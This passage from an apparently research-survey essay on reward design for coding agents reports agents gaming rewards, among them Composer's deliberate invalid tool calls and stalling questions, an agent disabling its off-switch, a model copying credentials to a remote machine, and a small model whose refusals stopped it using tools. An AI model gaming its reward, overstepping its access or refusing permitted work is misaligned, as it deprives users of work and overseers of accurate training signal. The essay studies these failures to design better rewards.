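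A penalty on the size of an edit applies to welcome tests as well as unwanted features. This hardly matters when the task is to write a single function, because the model returns only that function. In whole projects, however, Goel and colleagues found that tests made up most of the extra edits they counted on SWE-bench Verified, and that these tests caught about two thirds of the bugs the researchers planted.

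Whether training discourages a model from writing tests depends on what its edits are compared with. SWE-bench stores programmers' tests apart from their fixes, so a model that learns from the fixes alone will treat every test as unneeded. RECAP's main source of examples separates them in the same way. A model developer who wants tests could leave test files out when measuring the size of an edit, or compare them with the tests that the project's own programmers wrote.

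Some tasks do require edits in many places. Renaming a function, for example, means changing every piece of code that calls it. Zhong and colleagues found that their trained model often failed to complete such changes. In one task that required replacing one error type with another, the untrained model made the simple substitution, while the trained model kept the old type and made an unrelated change.

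This happened even though the reward measured each edit against the developer's own, which should have allowed for a wide change. The partial credit may be the cause, because an incomplete edit can still earn points for building and for passing the old tests. Ke and colleagues' reward avoids this by giving no points to a failed repair and by comparing correct repairs only with each other. A repair that touches ten files is therefore not penalised if every correct repair of that bug has to touch those ten files.

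That protection depends on the tests. Suppose the date parser's fix also requires a change in a reporting module that no test covers. A repair that omits this change still passes. Outcome rewards alone would give it the same score as the complete repair, but a size penalty gives it a higher score because it is smaller. The penalty is therefore safest on projects with thorough tests and on bugs that can be fixed in one place.

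## Rewards for staying in scope, asking and stopping

An agent can delete a folder, loosen a security setting or email a customer without changing the code it hands in, so a penalty on the size of its code edits doesn't apply to these actions. A training score can discourage them only if it depends on what happened to the rest of the environment or on whether the agent asked first.

### Penalties on disturbing the environment

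The most general approach charges an agent for lasting changes to its surroundings, so that nobody has to list the bad changes in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured lasting change by what an action makes impossible. Call each complete arrangement of the environment a state. Their penalty compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing:

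*penalty = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0)*

In the simplest version, R(a, x) is 1 if the agent can get from state a to state x and 0 if it can't. The agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty.

Suppose a folder holds a junk file and the only copy of a password file, and the agent can delete either. The folder has four possible states, one for each combination of files, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. Deleting the junk puts two of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Deleting the passwords as well puts one more out of reach and adds 0.25. If removing the junk earns a reward of 1 and the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the agent scores 0.5 for deleting only the junk, 0.25 for deleting both and 0 for doing nothing, so it leaves the passwords alone. If β is above 2, doing nothing scores best.

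The penalty does not depend on which file the user values. It protects the passwords only because the task doesn't require deleting them. If the agent could restore both files from a backup, it would incur no penalty for deleting either one.

Krakovna and colleagues tested a relative reachability penalty in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. An agent without the penalty took that path, and an agent with it took a slightly longer one.

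The choice of baseline can give an agent strange incentives. In another simulated world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed this incentive. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took a dish of sushi off a belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. A coding agent with the same incentive might block a colleague's script from deleting old logs.

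In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) replaced the reachable states with a set of other goals, often chosen at random. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for any change, loss or gain, in how well it could pursue those goals. It got the best outcome in all five of their grid worlds. The version of relative reachability they tested failed in two, although they expected it to pass if it used the same baseline and treated gains the same way.

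One of those failures was disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode. A penalty on losses alone did not discourage this, because disabling the switch removes no options. The penalty on gains did discourage it, and the agent let itself be switched off. This worked only for an agent that planned ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error disabled the switch.

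Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved their tests to a game with billions of states, where an agent building or clearing patterns of cells can wreck other patterns nearby. On four tasks, the penalised agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects that an unpenalised agent with the same learning algorithm caused. It earned more reward on two tasks, about the same on one and less on the other. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

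They also tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from the start. On the three tasks where little changed by itself, this limited side effects at least about as well as their other method, though the agent earned somewhat less reward. On the fourth, where new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing. Coding agents train in isolated copies of a project, where little changes unless the agent changes it, so comparing with the starting state may be enough for them. On a live server, this penalty would also count changes made by others against the agent.

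The more refined penalties are hard to apply to real software. Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond grid worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that such measures require observing the state of the environment, which an agent in the open world cannot fully do. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the idea to language-model agents, but used it to choose between proposed actions at run time rather than to train the agent.

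If someone made such a penalty practical, it would discourage extra actions that help an attempt pass but damage something else, because the damage would then lower the reward. It would do little to discourage needless code, which is easy to reverse with version control.

### Checks on the whole environment

A training task can instead specify exactly what should change. *StateForge* (2026) describes a reward based on this approach for agents that use tools. The environment records its state before and after an attempt, and the reward compares the actual changes with the intended ones. The agent gets credit for each intended change, none for a missing or incorrect one, and a penalty for anything else it altered. Only an exact match earns the full reward. This reward makes up 90% of the training score, and correct formatting of actions makes up the other 10%.

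In the folder-tidying case, the intended change would be to delete two junk files and leave the other three as they are. An agent that deletes all five would no longer get full marks, and neither would one that deletes nothing. Qu and colleagues built their trap scenarios as a test, but their detection rules could also be used to penalize agents in training.

This reward stops side actions from earning credit just because the tests ignore them. It suits tasks with one right final state, such as bookings and file management. Code repairs have many right final states, so a developer would have to use tests to check the contents of the files the agent may change, and apply the exact comparison to everything else.

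An agent could still do things that leave no trace in the final state, such as reading a private file, or switching off a safeguard and switching it back on before the end. When GPT-5.6 Sol copied credentials to a remote machine, a check would have detected the copy only if it covered that machine's files. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agent had permission.

In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) check the sequence of actions as well as the result. They label each tool in their simulated office by whether it computes, reads, writes or destroys. "Destructive" covers anything the agent can't take back, including sending an email. A program replays the attempt and checks that the user confirmed each destructive action beforehand, that the agent looked at data before changing it, and that it never repeated an action such as creating an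 event. The check requires no human or language-model judge.

They used the environment to produce examples for imitation, so their results don't show what a reward would do. Training raised the task success of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools it had never used. The habit of confirming first only partly carried over to the new tools. The model apparently learned which tool names require confirmation, and adding the effect labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. An agent trained on planted temptations could similarly learn to avoid particular traps and still overreach elsewhere.

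Such labels also work poorly for a command line, where one tool can read a file, install a package or erase a disk. An agent can easily satisfy a confirmation rule without getting informed approval, for instance by burying a deletion in a long proposal that the user approves without reading.

Developers can also remove what leads an agent to misbehave instead of training the agent to resist it. Do and colleagues took this approach with Code-Kit, which changes an agent's instructions and tools but not its weights. They measured the average rate of 11 kinds of misbehaviour in agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

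| Change to the agent | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Five narrow tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Code-Kit: rules and tools chosen for each task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

The rules alone did little, perhaps because they were general advice, such as to inspect relevant files, rather than a specific prohibition. One of the narrow tools can edit only a single function, which makes some kinds of overreach harder.

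About half of Code-Kit's improvement came from agents reading the right files and completing the task, which has little to do with scope. But edits to unrelated files also fell, from 5.3% to 1.7% in smolagents and from 15.2% to 10.1% in OpenHands. Needless changes to the environment fell in OpenHands but rose slightly in smolagents. Agents in OpenHands could still bypass the narrow tools because the ordinary file editor and command line remained available.

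### Judges that score scope and disclosure

A language model could judge whether the user would have welcomed a rewritten helper function and whether the agent's final message mentioned it, which comparing files cannot determine. The model would read the request, the record of actions and the message against a written rubric. Lim and Neo's scale for grading sessions could serve as a starting point. The model could also penalise purely cosmetic extras, which an environment check would miss because they do no damage.

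The judge has to be accurate, because training will also reinforce its mistakes. Do and colleagues compared three judges with the majority vote of three people on a sample of 200 runs. On whether the agent had changed its environment unnecessarily, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 74.0%. Agreement can be high just because violations are rare. If one run in ten contained a violation, a judge that never reported any would agree with the majority 90% of the time.

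Lim and Neo's judge also raised false alarms. It flagged edits to comments and notes that their human reviewer let pass, so a penalty based on its verdicts would often punish an agent for changes the user didn't mind.

Rewarding disclosure can also teach an agent to overstep and then confess. In the invented date-parser group, extras raised the chance of passing by 25 points, which adds 0.25 to the expected reward. If the judge subtracts 0.4 for hidden extras but only 0.2 for disclosed ones, hidden extras lose 0.15 on balance and disclosed extras gain 0.05. To prevent this, the penalty for disclosed extras has to exceed 0.25 while staying below the penalty for hidden ones. Even then, an agent could disclose everything in a message so long that nobody finds the part that matters.

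The closest experiment with a judge as the source of reward graded questions, not scope. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained Clariti, a model with eight billion parameters that reads a vague bug report and writes questions for the user. A separate agent then attempts the repair with the answers. During training, a language model scored each set of questions on four points, and the researchers found a way to game each scoring scheme that left one out:

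- Without a penalty for redundancy, the model asked for facts already in the report, such as the exit code of a build that the report said had failed with exit code 1.
- Without a penalty for similarity, it relied on stock questions that suit almost any bug.
- Without a score for whether users could answer, it asked about internal details that they can't observe.
- Without a score for importance, it asked too often about things that make little difference to the repair.

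A set of questions that failed one stage earned nothing for the later ones. With questions from Clariti trained on the full reward, the agent solved 36.8% of 250 vague tasks, compared with 22.4% without questions and 41.6% with the complete reports. With GPT-5's questions it solved 35.6%, or three fewer tasks, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per task and Clariti asked 3.0. Leaving out the score for answerable questions reduced the success rate to 24.4%, so omitting one criterion from a rubric can remove most of the benefit.

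### When asking beats proceeding

How often an agent should ask depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Let p be the chance that the agent has misread the request, U the cost of undoing the work if it has, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Proceeding costs p × U on average and asking costs c, so asking is better when

*p > c / U*

Suppose a question takes three minutes of the user's time. The other figures here are also invented.

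| Action in doubt | Cost of undoing it | Ask if the chance of misreading is above |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | 1 minute | Never worth asking |
| Upgrading the date library | 30 minutes | 10% |
| Changing how a database stores dates | 5 hours | 1% |
| Emailing every customer | 50 hours of apologies | 0.1% |

This assumes that the user's answer resolves the agent's uncertainty. If users can answer only half the questions, the thresholds double. If the user is away and a question would hold up the work for an hour, asking about the library is no longer worthwhile. The agent can then fix the bug, leave the library alone and suggest the upgrade in its final message, which avoids both the delay and the risk of an unwanted upgrade.

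An ordinary coding check measures neither of these factors, since a wrong guess loses the same reward whether the user could undo it in a minute or not at all. Adding a simulated user to training at least makes it possible for the agent to earn more reward by asking a question.

### Training with simulated users

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made precise software requests vague. A language model that could see the original request played the user. The agent had to find the functions that needed changing, and it could ask the user questions as it worked.

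The reward combined task success, the quality of the agent's questions, and how well the agent followed the user's preferences about interaction, such as asking everything at the beginning. For question quality, it subtracted 0.1 for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that required the user to look something up, and added 0.05 if every question was easy. If success is worth 1, a question that requires research therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

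The researchers trained the same 36-billion-parameter model with different combinations of these rewards. All scores are out of 100.

| Reward | Finding the functions | Sessions with little effort for the user | Following preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Success and question quality | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
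| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

An agent rewarded only for success learned the task as well as it did under any other combination of rewards, but it became worse at following the user's preferences and no better at sparing the user effort. Adding the other two rewards barely reduced task performance. With all three, the agent went from asking questions on 50% of vague requests to asking on 100%, and it still seldom asked about precise ones.

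When Sun and colleagues left out the reward for question quality, the agent asked more and more questions that were burdensome or impossible to answer. This fits the theory that agents guess because asking earns no reward, since asking increased once a user was there to reply. But that run also rewarded the agent for following user preferences, some of which concern how much to ask. The researchers also did not report how often a copy of the agent trained without a user would ask, and testing the theory requires that comparison.

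The agent was trained only to find functions, in an environment where it couldn't edit anything. On 100 full repair tasks with vague requests, the number of questions it asked per task rose from 0.1 to 1.8, and its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. On precise requests, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents. The participants gave the trained model an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained one and 3.79 for GPT-5. They judged the number of questions about right in 79% of sessions. Some complained of excessive or generic questions and over-engineering, so an agent that asks more can still build too much. The participants could see the full problem description and the correct patch, which made them better at answering the agents' questions than most users would be.

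Other work also offers little evidence from real people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that an earlier project, UserRL, tested its agents with only five participants and used a procedure vulnerable to data leakage.

A bonus for asking is easy to game, because the agent can collect it with a pointless question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) tested this on question answering. A bonus for asking when a query was ambiguous led the model to ask more often, but its questions were less productive. A reward based on how much each exchange helped towards the right answer produced useful questions, but few of them. Combining the two rewards worked best in these tests, which used a simulated user who always cooperated.

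Showing a model what not to do may not teach it to ask. Kovalenko and Redchych gave their agents tasks in which a name matched more than one contact. None of the trained versions, including those trained to suppress wrong actions, learned to ask which person the user meant. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that training examples must show the wanted behaviour itself.

### Feedback from real users

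Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, published by Cursor in March 2026) describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result for regressions. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

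In principle, a reward based on users' reactions covers everything a test leaves out. A user who removes an unwanted feature or complains about a changed setting lowers the reward, and a user is always there to answer a question. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor doesn't give margins of error or separate complaints about scope from other complaints.

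Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it "wouldn't get punished for code it didn't write". Cursor wants the model to ask about ambiguous requests and to avoid over-eager editing, but the incentive to put off edits never reversed. Left alone, it would have made the rate of editing fall steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward, though it does not say how.

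To see why this happens, suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. Asking then has the higher expected reward whenever the model estimates a less than 50% chance that the user will keep the edit. That includes requests that are clear but hard to carry out. The task is still hard after the user answers, so asking again is still the better choice.

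A developer could remove the incentive by scoring the whole exchange and subtracting a small penalty for each question. A question would then raise the score only if it improved the eventual edit.

Composer also learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so these failures stayed out of the training data. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures.

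Even with such repairs, live feedback misses changes that users don't notice. The session logs contain many unrequested actions that drew no visible complaint. An agent could therefore learn to make its unrequested changes hard to notice. The training also exposes real customers to the latest version's mistakes.

### When the smallest change is wrong

An agent that changes less isn't always safer, although most of these signals are designed as if it were. Suppose a company's billing and reporting pages use the same date parser, and a user asks for billing to accept dates such as 31.12.2026. The agent can add a special case to the billing page or change the shared parser, which also affects reporting. Both edits are short, and both pass the tests if none covers dates with dots in the reports.

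If the new format is meant only for billing, changing the shared parser alters the reports without permission. But if the company is adopting the format everywhere, adding a special case for billing is the mistake, because the reports will keep rejecting valid dates and the project will have two versions of one rule to keep in step. A penalty on edit size favours whichever change is shorter, while a penalty on wider effects favours the special case even when the company's documents call for changing the shared parser.

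The right choice depends on what the request and the project establish. A training set could include three versions of the task: one in which the documents limit the format to billing, one in which they apply it everywhere, and one in which nothing shows where it should apply. Training would reward the local change in the first version, the shared change in the second and a question in the third. An agent that always made the local change, always changed the shared code or always asked would succeed in only one of the three versions, so it would have to use the evidence to do better.

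It is easy to teach an agent too much restraint, so the penalty for doing too little needs as much care as the penalty for doing too much. Kovalenko and Redchych found that widely used public training data contained many stock refusals. A small model trained on that data learned not to use its tools, and its score on part of a standard tool-use test fell from 88.0 to 31.4. Removing the refusals brought the score back to 84.8. The model had looked perfect on the researchers' own tasks, so a developer who tested only for overreach would have missed the problem.
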